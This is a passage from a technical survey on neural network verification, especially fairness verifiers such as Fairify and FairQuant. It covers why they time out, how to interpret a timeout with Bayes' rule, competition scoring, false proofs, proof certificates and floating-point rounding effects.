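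### Where branch and bound spends its time

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe a general procedure that covers several earlier verifiers, including ReluVal. The verifier first rewrites the property so that it holds exactly when a certain output is always above 0. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an unsettled part of the problem.
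2. Split it, either by dividing an attribute's range or by fixing a neuron as active or inactive.
3. Calculate a lower limit on the output in each new part, and discard the part if the limit is above 0.
4. Try some actual inputs from the part, and stop if one of them is a counterexample.

If no parts remain, the verifier has proved the property. The running time is the number of parts multiplied by the average time per part, so a verifier can run out of time because there are too many parts or because they take too long on average.

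The time per part grows with the size of the network. Bunel and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds to calculate each limit on an image classifier with 1,226 ReLU neurons, and more than two seconds on a version with 4,804. At that speed, they could do fewer than 1,800 calculations in an hour, too few to finish a search in which every branch is ten splits deep.

The number of parts depends heavily on how tight the limits are and where the verifier splits. Bunel and colleagues tested 188 properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Reluplex, an earlier verifier, settled 79.26 per cent of them within two hours each. Their best method settled 98.40 per cent within one hour each, and it matched Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. On a sample of 20 properties, it took longer than Reluplex on each part (1.81 seconds compared with 0.30), so its advantage came from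 examining far fewer parts. It recalculated all its limits after each split and chose the split that seemed likely to raise the lower limit most. Some of the gap may also come from the faster commercial software it used for the underlying calculations.

Tighter limits are not always worth the extra computing time. For large image networks, Bunel and colleagues often found it better to use rough limits that are quick to calculate, even though the search then has to check many more parts.

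Search order matters mainly when a counterexample exists. A better order helps much less with a proof, because the verifier has to settle every part anyway. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, a verifier that takes parts in the order it created them examines seven before it finds a counterexample, but only five if it starts with the parts whose limits are furthest below 0. On 690 robustness problems, their ordering made verification up to 80 times as fast, with the largest gains on properties that turned out to be false.

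Fairify checks its regions in random order, so a short run can easily miss a rare violation. If it had checked only 12 of GC4's 201 regions, it would have had about a 12 per cent chance of checking at least one of the two that returned SAT.

### VeriStress-GT: problems with known answers

A timeout is hard to diagnose when nobody knows the right answer. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by constructing networks for which they know the answer in advance. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine ways to construct such networks, each with settings that make a problem harder without changing its answer. They used it to create 225 robustness problems without counterexamples, so the right answer is always UNSAT. For 22 of these, however, the evidence for that answer is a numerical search from 50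 random starting points, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

One method uses pairs of neurons that can't both be inactive. Suppose an input x lies between −2 and 2, and two neurons have the sums x + 1 and 1 − x. Each sum runs from −1 to 3, so both neurons are uncertain. But the sums always add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. A verifier that calculates limits for each neuron separately has to allow for both neurons being inactive, which can't happen.

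Another method uses pairs of neurons that receive the same sum plus different constants. The output of the neuron with the larger constant is always at least as large as the other's, but separate limits don't capture this either. The verifiers in the test answered between 31 and 36 of the 46 problems of this kind correctly. Fairness queries contain many such pairs because each neuron in the first hidden layer appears in both copies of the network, where the unprotected attributes contribute the same amount and the protected attribute adds a different constant. In the hiring network, for example, the man's sum in h2 is always 0.7 higher than the woman's.

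Troxell and colleagues gave five leading verifiers 600 seconds for each problem:

| Verifier | UNSAT (correct) | SAT (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Across the five tools, 186 results were errors or unsupported networks, and 166 were timeouts or unknowns. A user who assumed that every missing answer was a timeout would be wrong about more than half of them.

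All eight SAT results are false. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerance, the small error a verifier allows in its arithmetic. Some arose when the neighbourhood reached 99.9 per cent of the distance to the nearest counterexample.

#### A bug in handling "or"

Troxell and colleagues found a more serious fault in a popular verifier, which they don't name, when they separately tested problems that do have counterexamples. Some specifications describe a violation as one condition or another. The verifier should return SAT if either is possible, but one of its routines returned only the result for the condition it checked last. If the first condition was possible and the last was not, the verifier returned UNSAT, wrongly reporting that the property had been proved. The developers have since fixed this.

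Fairify's formula has the same structure. It counts a violation when either the first person's score is negative and the second's is positive, or the reverse. If a query fixes the man as the first person, every violation the formula counts in the hiring network meets the first condition, because his score is negative and the woman's is positive. A verifier with this bug could find such a violation, then check the reverse condition, find nothing and report the network as fair.

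#### What makes a problem hard

To explain the timeouts, Troxell and colleagues measure five features of each problem, which together they call its difficulty profile:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Minimum margin | The smallest distance from a violation among sampled inputs |
| Relative gap | How far simple interval limits fall below that margin, relative to its size |
| Unstable fraction | The share of neurons that are uncertain |
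| Local complexity | How many different linear formulas the network follows across the sampled inputs |
| Effective dimension | How many inputs the margin depends on |

No single feature explains every timeout. In a set of 90 image problems, the last 16 had relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest, which suggests loose limits. In another set, seven problems that at most two verifiers could prove all had effective dimensions above 1,000. Features also interact. For example, a high share of uncertain neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin depended on only a few inputs. These are associations, and none of the problems concerns fairness, but each feature suggests something a developer could check.

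Troxell and colleagues left the number of parameters out of the profile because it doesn't separate easy large networks from hard small ones. A smaller experiment supports this choice. It ran α-β-CROWN on polynomial networks, whose neurons raise their sums to a power, with five problems per setting and a 300-second limit. Increasing the inputs from 50 to 300, or the hidden neurons from 50 to 500, made little difference, and the verifier solved every problem. But when the gap between the neighbourhood and a known point on the decision boundary shrank from 0.005 to 0.001 and then 0.0001, the number solved fell from five to four and then one.

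### Predicting a timeout during the run

A user has to decide whether to let a slow run continue. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained a model to automate this decision. Every ten seconds, the model predicts whether the verifier will finish within its 600-second limit, and it stops the run if it predicts with at least 99 per cent confidence that the verifier won't.

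The model's inputs include features of the problem, such as the initial limits and the number of uncertain neurons, and measures of progress, such as the current limits, the depth of the search and the share of branches already proved. In tests with three verifiers on up to 11 sets of image problems, the model identified 84 per cent of timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded after the first ten seconds. It cut total running time by 64 per cent.

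Early stopping can save a lot of time when a verifier spends most of its time on problems it fails to solve. In one set of 500 problems, α-β-CROWN solved 193 and failed on the other 307. At 600 seconds each, the failures took about 51.2 of the set's 51.7 hours, so the successes took about ten seconds each on average. With early stopping, the verifier solved 192 problems and the set took 2.5 hours.

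Early stopping doesn't settle any problem, since a stopped run returns "unknown". It could still help a tool like Fairify, which lost at least 200 seconds on every region of AC11 and could have used that time to try other regions. The model would first need training on similar runs, and Kaulen and colleagues tested it only on image robustness.

### When more time would not help

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time, because it has to store every region it hasn't yet settled. How many it stores depends on the search order. FairQuant always takes the newest region next and stops at depth 20, so it never has more than about 20 regions waiting. If it finished each level before starting the next, it could have up to a million waiting.

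FairQuant's depth limit, Libra's budget and the loose limits of an incomplete method can also leave regions undecided with time to spare.

Sometimes the verifier can't process a fairness query at all. Biswas and Rajan tried several robustness verifiers through a shared framework called DNNV, but these accept only one network input per query, and a fairness query needs two, one for each person being compared. Huang and colleagues got around this restriction by merging the two copies of the network into one.

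### Which remedy suits which cause

| Cause | Typical sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The settled share is still rising | A longer run |
| Loose limits | Limits include 0, but sampled scores are far from it | Tighter limits or finer regions |
| Many uncertain neurons | Pruning removes few neurons | Finer regions, better choice of splits |
| Scores near the threshold | Many sampled scores are close to 0 | Finer regions there, or a method that keeps pairs together |
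| Poor search order | Large areas remain unexamined | Starting with the most suspicious parts |
| Too little memory | The run stops before its time limit | Newest-first order or more memory |
| Depth or size limit | The run ends early with undecided regions | A higher limit |
| Unsupported query | The tool returns an error | Another tool or a rewritten query |

Biswas and Rajan's second run on their six undecided networks gives some evidence about the first three remedies. They doubled both time limits and reduced the maximum width of an attribute's range from 100 to 10 for the bank and credit networks and from 10 to 6 for the census networks. The table compares the two runs.

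| Network | Neurons removed by sound pruning, first run | Second run | Regions settled, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4 | 67% | 92% | 0 of 8 | 19 of 24 |
| AC7 | 59% | 77% | 7 of 14 | 15 of 21 |
| AC12 | 29% | 41% | 7 of 16 | 29 of 35 |
| BM8 | 79% | 85% | 16 of 23 | 41 of 48 |
| AC11 | 11% | 21% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| GC5 | 59% | 60% | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

For GC5, pruning barely improved and the extra time made no difference. AC4 improved most, because the finer regions let Fairify remove most of the neurons it had previously left in place. Biswas and Rajan changed the time and the regions together, so the comparison can't completely separate their effects, but it suggests that doubling the time helps little when pruning fails. Using finer regions also means checking many more of them, which makes a "verified" result for the whole domain harder to reach.

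A verifier can compute tighter limits by adding constraints. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a verifier that derives these constraints from an initial search and uses them in all its later calculations.

A verifier can also reuse work from earlier runs. Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of neuron cases that a verifier has proved impossible, so that later queries on the same network can skip them. In the hiring network, h2 can't be active for the woman and inactive for the man. A verifier that has proved this for the whole domain can apply it in every region. But a combination that is impossible in one region may be possible in the next, so Elsaleh and colleagues reuse a result only when the new query lies entirely within the old one. Reusing results made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

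A verifier can save the unfinished parts of a search and start a later run from them instead of from the beginning. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this generally speeds up verification substantially but can slow it down when the verifier has saved too many parts.

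## Is a network that timed out more likely to be fair or unfair?

A timeout doesn't show whether a network is fair, but it can be evidence that makes one answer more likely. If a tool finds counterexample pairs quickly and proofs slowly, the networks it leaves undecided will include a larger share of fair ones than the whole set did. The likelihood that an undecided network is fair also depends on how common unfair networks are in the whole set. In the two studies that ran Fairify, every undecided network that a later run settled was unfair.

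### What became of the undecided networks

Biswas and Rajan's first run of Fairify left six of their 25 networks undecided, and they ran it on those six again with doubled time limits and smaller regions. Kim and colleagues later ran both Fairify and FairQuant on the same six, but often with a different protected attribute.

| Network | Attribute, Biswas and Rajan | Fairify, second run | Attribute, Kim and colleagues | Fairify, rerun | Counterexamples found by FairQuant |
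|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM8 | Age | Falsified (4 regions) | Age | Falsified (1 region) | 3,074 |
| GC5 | Sex | Undecided | Age | Undecided | 9 |
| AC4 | Race | Falsified (15 regions) | Sex | Undecided | 61,324 |
| AC7 | Race | Undecided | Sex | Undecided | 25,588 |
| AC11 | Race | Undecided | Sex | Undecided | 24,516 |
| AC12 | Race | Falsified (3 regions) | Sex | Undecided | 8,824 |

The falsification of AC12 in the second run is less certain than the other two. Fairify reported counterexamples in three regions of AC12, but it settled three of the network's regions only after heuristic pruning, which can change a network's decisions. All three counterexamples could therefore belong to pruned copies of AC12. BM8 and AC4 each have more regions with counterexamples than regions settled after heuristic pruning, so each has at least one counterexample that holds for the original network.

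The attribute tested matters because a network's decisions can depend on one attribute and not another. FairQuant's nine counterexamples for GC5 prove that age can change its decisions, but Biswas and Rajan tested it for sex. Their original queries about GC5, AC7 and AC11 are still undecided in both studies. Biswas and Rajan say their results were consistent across protected attributes, so AC7 and AC11, which are unfair with respect to sex, are more likely to be unfair with respect to race too. But the results differed for AC5, where Fairify found counterexamples for race in the first study and none for sex in the second.

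Fairify found no counterexample in 12 of the 32 networks in Kim and colleagues' study: GC5, five census networks and six of the seven COMPAS networks. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 12. Its whole run took under ten seconds on seven of them and eight minutes on the slowest.

This is strong evidence that a Fairify timeout is no reason to assume that a network is fair. It doesn't show that networks that time out are more likely to be unfair than others, because the 20 networks that Fairify falsified were unfair too. The set contained no fair networks, so the study doesn't measure how often Fairify times out on them. On three of the 12, Fairify was still pruning the network and hadn't started looking for unfairness when it ran out of time (compas-5) or memory (compas-6 and compas-7).

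A timeout didn't mean that violations were rare, either. FairQuant certified a median of 32 per cent of the domain for the five census networks on which Fairify found no counterexample, and 80 per cent for the seven on which Fairify found one. Some of that gap may exist because the five networks are harder for both tools, since loose limits also lower the share that FairQuant can certify.

### BM8: the same question, a different answer

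BM8 is the only one of the six networks that both studies tested on the same attribute, and it shows how much a result can depend on luck. In the first run, Fairify settled 16 of the 510 regions and found no counterexample. In Kim and colleagues' rerun, it settled only six, but one of them contained a counterexample pair. The network and the time limits were the same, but Fairify checks regions in random order.

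Together, the two runs settled 22 regions and found a counterexample in one. If that is the typical rate, a run that settles 16 regions will miss every violation almost half the time. An undecided result for BM8 was therefore weak evidence of fairness, and a second run with a new random order was an easy way to test it.

Repeating the run helps less when the network itself is hard for the tool to analyze. All 14 undecided runs among Biswas and Rajan's 100 variant queries involved GC5, AC7, AC11 or AC12, and GC5, AC7 and AC11 stayed undecided in every variant.

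### When unsolved cases are mostly safe

Fairify has no quick search for counterexamples, since it uses random inputs only to find which neurons are active for heuristic pruning. Robustness verifiers often begin with such a search. A common method is projected gradient descent, which starts from one input and repeatedly shifts it towards a violation without leaving the permitted range. If a good search has already failed, the property is more likely to hold in the problems that remain unsolved.

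The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives some evidence of this. The table uses the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues. The last two columns compare each tool with the winner, α-β-CROWN, which found 1,082 violations and proved 1,493 properties.

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Fewer violations than winner | Fewer proofs than winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 27 | 111 |
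| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 64 | 419 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 136 | 567 |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 296 | 683 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 | 728 | 746 |

When PyRAT, NeuralSAT and CORA failed on a problem that the winner solved, the property usually held. Proofs make up 87 per cent of the gap between PyRAT's total and the winner's, and about 80 per cent of the gap for NeuralSAT and for CORA, although only 58 per cent of the winner's answers were proofs. These figures are approximate, because each tool may also have solved problems that the winner didn't, and PyRAT and CORA skipped some sets of problems.

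NNV is the exception, because its shortfall is split almost evenly between violations and proofs. It searches for counterexamples first, but it simulates a fixed number of inputs and found only a third as many violations as the winner. A timeout after an initial search is evidence of safety only if the search finds most of the violations that exist.

How likely a timed-out property is to hold depends as much on how the problems were chosen as on the tool. For a set of image problems called ViT, the organisers removed almost every case in which projected gradient descent could find a counterexample, using up to 1,000 starting points per image. If a tool times out on one of the remaining problems, the property probably holds. In another set, SoundnessBench, every problem has a counterexample that the designers hid from standard searches, so every property that times out there fails.

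### How the competition scores a missing answer

The competition's scoring, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong one, discourages guessing. Suppose a tool hasn't finished a proof but has some reason to think that the property holds, with probability p. If it guesses "holds", its expected score is

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

which is positive only if p is above 93.75 per cent. A tool that is 90 per cent sure would lose six points on average by guessing, so it should return "unknown". A score of zero therefore covers both problems about which the tool learned nothing and problems that it had almost settled.

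The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count "holds" as correct unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore earn full points for answering "holds" even if a counterexample exists, as long as no other tool finds one.

SobolBox samples a network's outputs and answers "holds" if they seem to rule out a violation. Its developer describes this method as high-confidence but unsound. In the 2025 competition, 1,122 of these answers initially counted as correct, more than PyRAT's total. When the organisers also scored the results with a rule that accepted counterexamples within a rounding tolerance of one millionth, 382 of SobolBox's answers changed from correct to wrong.

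*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check. The counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's "holds" answer wrong. So two tools can give opposite answers to the same problem and both earn 10 points.

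Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems. α-β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. Vibecheck was new, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple came ninth. It is a deliberately basic verifier that runs projected gradient descent and then two bound-propagation methods, the second with optimised bounds. Agate came last, partly because a bug corrupted the counterexamples it returned. A tool can therefore find a violation and get no credit for it.

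None of the competition's problems concern fairness, so its results can't be used directly to interpret a fairness timeout. That could change, because the 2026 competition adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, which can describe properties that involve two runs of the same network, such as individual fairness.

### When unsolved cases are mostly violations

Robustness problems can also show the reverse pattern if the tool is poor at finding counterexamples. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each problem, the solver had to determine whether any change to an image, up to a set size, could make the network misread it.

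With an hour per problem, SYMPHONY proved 285 properties, found 36 violations, timed out 474 times and ended in an error three times. Bosman and colleagues report that most of the problems they expected to be violations timed out, and suggest this is because SYMPHONY lacks the specialised searches that leading verifiers use. For one network, SYMPHONY found no violations in 255 problems, even though the tests included large changes to the images.

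Bosman and colleagues mainly tested warm-starting, which reuses work from a problem the solver has already finished. SYMPHONY kept the tree of cases from one problem and started from it on a similar one, such as the same image with a slightly larger permitted change. They report that this solved 300 of the 474 problems that had timed out, although the figures in their results table add up to 255. In one group of 140 such problems, SYMPHONY had failed to finish in an hour but needed less than six minutes on average with a warm start. Whether a problem timed out therefore depended heavily on where the search began.

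Warm-starting was much less useful for violations that SYMPHONY could already find. When both the old and the new problem had a counterexample, it slowed the solver down in 116 of 120 cases, from an average of 142 seconds to 731. Bosman and colleagues do not report how many of the timeouts that warm-starting resolved were violations, so we can't tell from the study what share of the original timeouts were violations.

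### Calculating the probability

Bayes' rule combines the share of networks that are unfair with the tool's timeout rates:

P(unfair | timeout) = P(timeout | unfair) × P(unfair) / [P(timeout | unfair) × P(unfair) + P(timeout | fair) × P(fair)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(timeout | unfair) is the share of unfair networks on which the tool times out.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 networks are unfair, and two tools each time out on 80 per cent of the fair ones. The first tool times out on 20 per cent of the unfair networks. The second is much better at finding counterexamples, so it times out on only 1 per cent of the unfair networks.

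| Tool | Unfair networks that time out | Fair networks that time out | Chance that a timed-out network is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker search | 180 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 180/260 = 69% |
| Stronger search | 9 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 9/89 = 10% |

With the weaker search, a timeout lowers the chance that a network is unfair from 90 to 69 per cent. The timeout is evidence of fairness, but the network is still more likely to be unfair. With the stronger search, a network that times out is probably fair. A network that times out is equally likely to be fair or unfair when the tool times out on 8.9 per cent of unfair networks, because that leaves 80 unfair and 80 fair networks undecided.

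The starting share of unfair networks matters just as much. If only half the networks were unfair, one that timed out with the weaker search would have a 20 per cent chance of being unfair, instead of 69 per cent.

Fairify's census results allow a rough calculation with real timeout rates. Its 30-minute limit was too short to check all 16,000 regions, so Fairify would have left any fair census network undecided. If the second run was right about AC4 and AC12, at least ten of the 12 census networks are unfair with respect to race, and the first run left two of those ten undecided. If AC7 and AC11 are also unfair, the first run left four of 12 undecided. Fairify's timeout rate on unfair census networks was therefore between 20 and 33 per cent. If we again use the invented share of 90 per cent unfair, a network that timed out would have a 64 to 75 per cent chance of being unfair. The estimate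 rests on very few networks, but it suggests that Fairify is closer to the weaker tool in the table.

A longer time limit can change the answer as well. If a tool never proved a network fair but found a counterexample in half of the remaining unfair networks every ten minutes, about 112 of the 900 unfair networks and all 100 fair ones would be undecided after 30 minutes. Unfair networks would then make up 53 per cent of the undecided ones. After an hour, only 14 unfair networks would be left, and they would make up 12 per cent. But extra time without a result is evidence of fairness only if the tool is still making progress, and Fairify was not making progress on GC5.

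### What has to be known about the tool

A timeout is evidence about a network's fairness only if the tool times out at different rates on fair and unfair networks, and users need to know roughly what those rates are to interpret it. The rates have to come from similar networks, tested with the same tool settings and time limit. A timeout rate from checking small changes to images is a poor guide to how often the tool will time out when it searches across every possible borrower.

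The timeout rate for unfair networks is fairly easy to measure. A developer can collect networks with known counterexample pairs, hide the pairs from the tool and count how often it times out. The collection should include networks with rare violations, because a tool that finds common violations within seconds may still miss rare ones.

Fair networks are harder to find, since none of the 32 networks in Kim and colleagues' study was fair. A developer could make some by setting every weight attached to the protected attribute to zero, so that the attribute can't change any decision. These networks may be easier to verify than other fair ones, so the timeout rate measured on them could be too low. The VeriStress-GT problems described earlier serve the same purpose for robustness, and α-β-CROWN failed to settle 32 of the 225.

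The share of networks that are unfair is often the least certain input. All 32 networks in the study were unfair, but a developer who has trained a network to be fair could reasonably assume a lower share.

When these rates are unknown, searching separately for counterexamples is more useful than guessing the rates. If α-β-CROWN, which needed only seconds in Kim and colleagues' test, finds a counterexample pair, the network is unfair. If the search finds nothing, how strongly that suggests fairness depends on how often the search succeeds on networks with known violations.

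### How leaving out timeouts distorts the figures

Papers sometimes report results only for the problems their tool solved. This overstates the share of whichever answer the tool reaches more easily. In the invented example, the tool with the weaker search settles 720 unfair networks and 20 fair ones. If the timeouts are left out, 97 per cent of the networks appear unfair, although the true figure is 90 per cent.

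Bosman and colleagues publish their timeouts, so we can work out the range of results possible if no property had timed out. The last column gives this range, from every unsolved property failing to every one holding.

| Network | Held | Violated | Timeout or error | Share that held, solved problems only | Possible range for all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 146 | 91% | 40–96% |
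| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 139 | 82% | 42–91% |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 100% | 25–100% |

The third network would appear perfectly robust, although the solver settled only a quarter of its problems. Since SYMPHONY is poor at finding violations, the true shares are probably well below those in the fifth column.

Excluding the six undecided networks would distort Fairify's results in the other direction, because all 19 of the remaining networks are unfair. With the six included, the first run established only that between 76 and 100 per cent of the networks are unfair.

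Running times have the same problem. In one of Bosman and colleagues' comparisons, 113 problems took an average of 1,635 seconds without warm-starting. That average counts each timeout as one hour, although the solver would have needed at least that long to finish. Leaving out just the 28 timed-out problems that were later solved with warm-starting would lower the average to about 990 seconds and make the solver look much faster than it was.

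Readers can work out such ranges if a report gives the time limit and separate counts for verified, falsified, timed-out and otherwise undecided cases. Timeouts need their own count because a longer run might settle them, but it won't help a tool that ran out of memory or couldn't process the query.

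## When is a definite verdict wrong or beside the point?

A definite result can be false because the tool has a bug or because the deployed network rounds numbers differently. A true result can also mislead, since a counterexample pair may describe people who can't exist, and a network that passes may still discriminate through an attribute such as postcode.

### Checking a counterexample

A false "falsified" result is usually caught quickly, because anyone can run the two inputs through the network and compare the decisions. The check should use the network as deployed, because a pair that Fairify found after heuristic pruning, for example, may get equal decisions from the original network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested whether counterexamples still work in different software. They translated networks into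 C and reran the counterexamples that competition tools had found for 208 properties. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples still worked.

### Checking a proof

A "verified" result has no such test, so the tool has to supply a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate as a tree. Each branching point splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive, and each end point has a list of numbers that can be used to prove that its case contains no counterexample.

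For the hiring network with interview scores from 3 to 5, the tree would have four end points, one for each combination of cases for h2. Where h2 is active for both people, the man's score is 0.6x1 − 0.16x3 − 0.6. The numbers for this end point are 0.6 and 0.16. The checker multiplies x1 ≥ 3 by the first and x3 ≤ 5 by the second:

0.6x1 ≥ 1.8

0.16x3 ≤ 0.8

The man's score is therefore at least 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.4. The woman's is 0.6 higher, so both decisions are positive.

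A verifier may need a long search to find such numbers, but the checker only multiplies and adds. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if a rounding error leads the verifier to a false proof, the check fails at that end point and the user gets a warning.

The alternative is to prove that the verifier itself has no bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. A checker is much simpler, and researchers have already built one and proved it correct.

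Proof checking works today, but only for some tools. Marabou, a leading verifier, produces certificates and has a built-in checker. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), researchers have also checked its proofs outside the tool, in the language Imandra. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, so that the checker makes no rounding errors of its own. For bound propagation, *TorchLean* (2026) recalculates a verifier's bounds in the proof-checking language Lean and accepts them only if they match.

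The main obstacle to recording proofs is their size. A proof tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, so a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this point about Marabou. A method that always produced short proofs would settle the open problem of whether NP equals coNP.

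The annual competition still accepts "holds" without a proof, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring one as a longer-term goal. Fairify doesn't supply a proof. When the result for a region is UNSAT, it outputs only that answer and the pruned network. FairQuant's results would be easier to recheck, because a second program could recalculate the limits for each certified region, and there are at most about a million regions.

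### How often are proofs false?

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether verifiers report false proofs. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying everything else nearby correctly, then kept the 206 counterexamples that strong searches failed to find. A verifier that reports "holds" for a problem with one of these counterexamples is wrong.

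| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α-β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh activation, vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | |
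| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | |

α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both calculate limits with a shared library, which wrongly assumed that two settings of an average-pooling layer were always equal. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Two tools that agree are therefore weaker evidence than they seem if they share code.

Comparing tools can also miss a wrong verdict when only one of them reaches an answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in a set of vision transformer problems held, and no other tool had a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

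None of the false proofs involved fully connected ReLU networks, the kind that Fairify and FairQuant check. This is only mildly reassuring, because only 31 of the 206 counterexamples were for such networks, and the bug that Troxell and colleagues found affected "or" conditions, which fairness queries contain.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α-β-CROWN, gave 3,164 correct answers and one faulty one. NeuralSAT gave 94 faulty answers and nnenum gave 58. These counts don't include false proofs that no other tool exposed.

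### Rounding can change a decision

A bug-free verifier can still be wrong about the deployed network because computers round numbers. In the hiring network, this affects the man with an interview score of 1 and no experience. His h1 is 2.5 and his h2 is 0.5, so he scores exactly 0 and gets a negative decision, while the matching woman gets a positive one.

Double precision, a common 64-bit number format, can't store 0.2 or 0.7 exactly. Suppose the computer multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products in the order interview score, sex and experience, applies ReLU, then calculates 0.2h1 and subtracts h2. Then h2 comes to 0.49999999999999994, while 0.2h1, which is 0.2 × 2.5, rounds to exactly 0.5. The man's score is now about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is above 0, so he gets a positive decision and the pair is fair.

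Machine learning libraries usually use single precision, a 32-bit format, which gives yet another result. Many processors can also multiply and add in one step, rounding only once. If the computer starts from −h2 and adds 0.2h1 in this way, the decision changes again.

| Calculation | h2 | Man's score | Decision | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0 | Negative | Unfair |
| Double precision | 0.49999999999999994 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Positive | Fair |
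| Single precision | 0.5 | 0 | Negative | Unfair |
| Single precision, −h2 first, one rounding | 0.5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Positive | Fair |

The network is unfair in all four cases, because every other score is at least 0.04 away from the threshold and rounding can't move it across. But if the domain contained only this pair, "verified" and "falsified" would each be correct for some computers. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves more generally that a verifier sound for the exact network is not necessarily sound for the deployed one, where results depend on the order and precision of the operations.

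The competition's organisers face the same problem when they check counterexamples. They run each one on the same fixed software versions, which makes the check repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the threshold could still pass or fail depending on numerical details.

### Verifying the code itself

One way to avoid the rounding problem is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can already reason about rounding in C programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks with known answers. The tasks range from single activation functions to whole networks.

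| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the tasks correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, so about 22 per cent of their definite answers were wrong. The other 86 per cent were inconclusive. In most of these cases, the tool reached its limit of 15 minutes or 15 GB of memory, or encountered a mathematical function it doesn't support.

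Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms, which a user could catch by running the program on the reported inputs. The other ten, all from PeSCo, were false proofs. The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42 per cent of the tasks on average. For whole networks, the average was below 10 per cent in every category.

NeuroCodeBench tests software verifiers, and none of its tasks concerns fairness, so its error rates can't be applied to Fairify or FairQuant. But its results do show that these software verifiers can't yet replace a fairness tool's proof about the exact network with a proof about the running code.

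The tools can improve quickly once developers have tasks with known answers. ESBMC's wrong answers on these tasks fell from 295 to zero after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2025 version then solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

### People who cannot exist

A counterexample can be genuine and still describe nobody, because the input domain includes every combination of values, however absurd.

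The counterexample from the census network AC3 is probably of this kind. The census data record education twice, as a category and as a number, and each category has exactly one number. The region containing the pair allows ten categories and six numbers, so at most six of its 60 combinations can occur. Both people in the pair have category 9 and number 14. Under the usual alphabetical coding, category 9 is a bachelor's degree, but number 14 is a master's.

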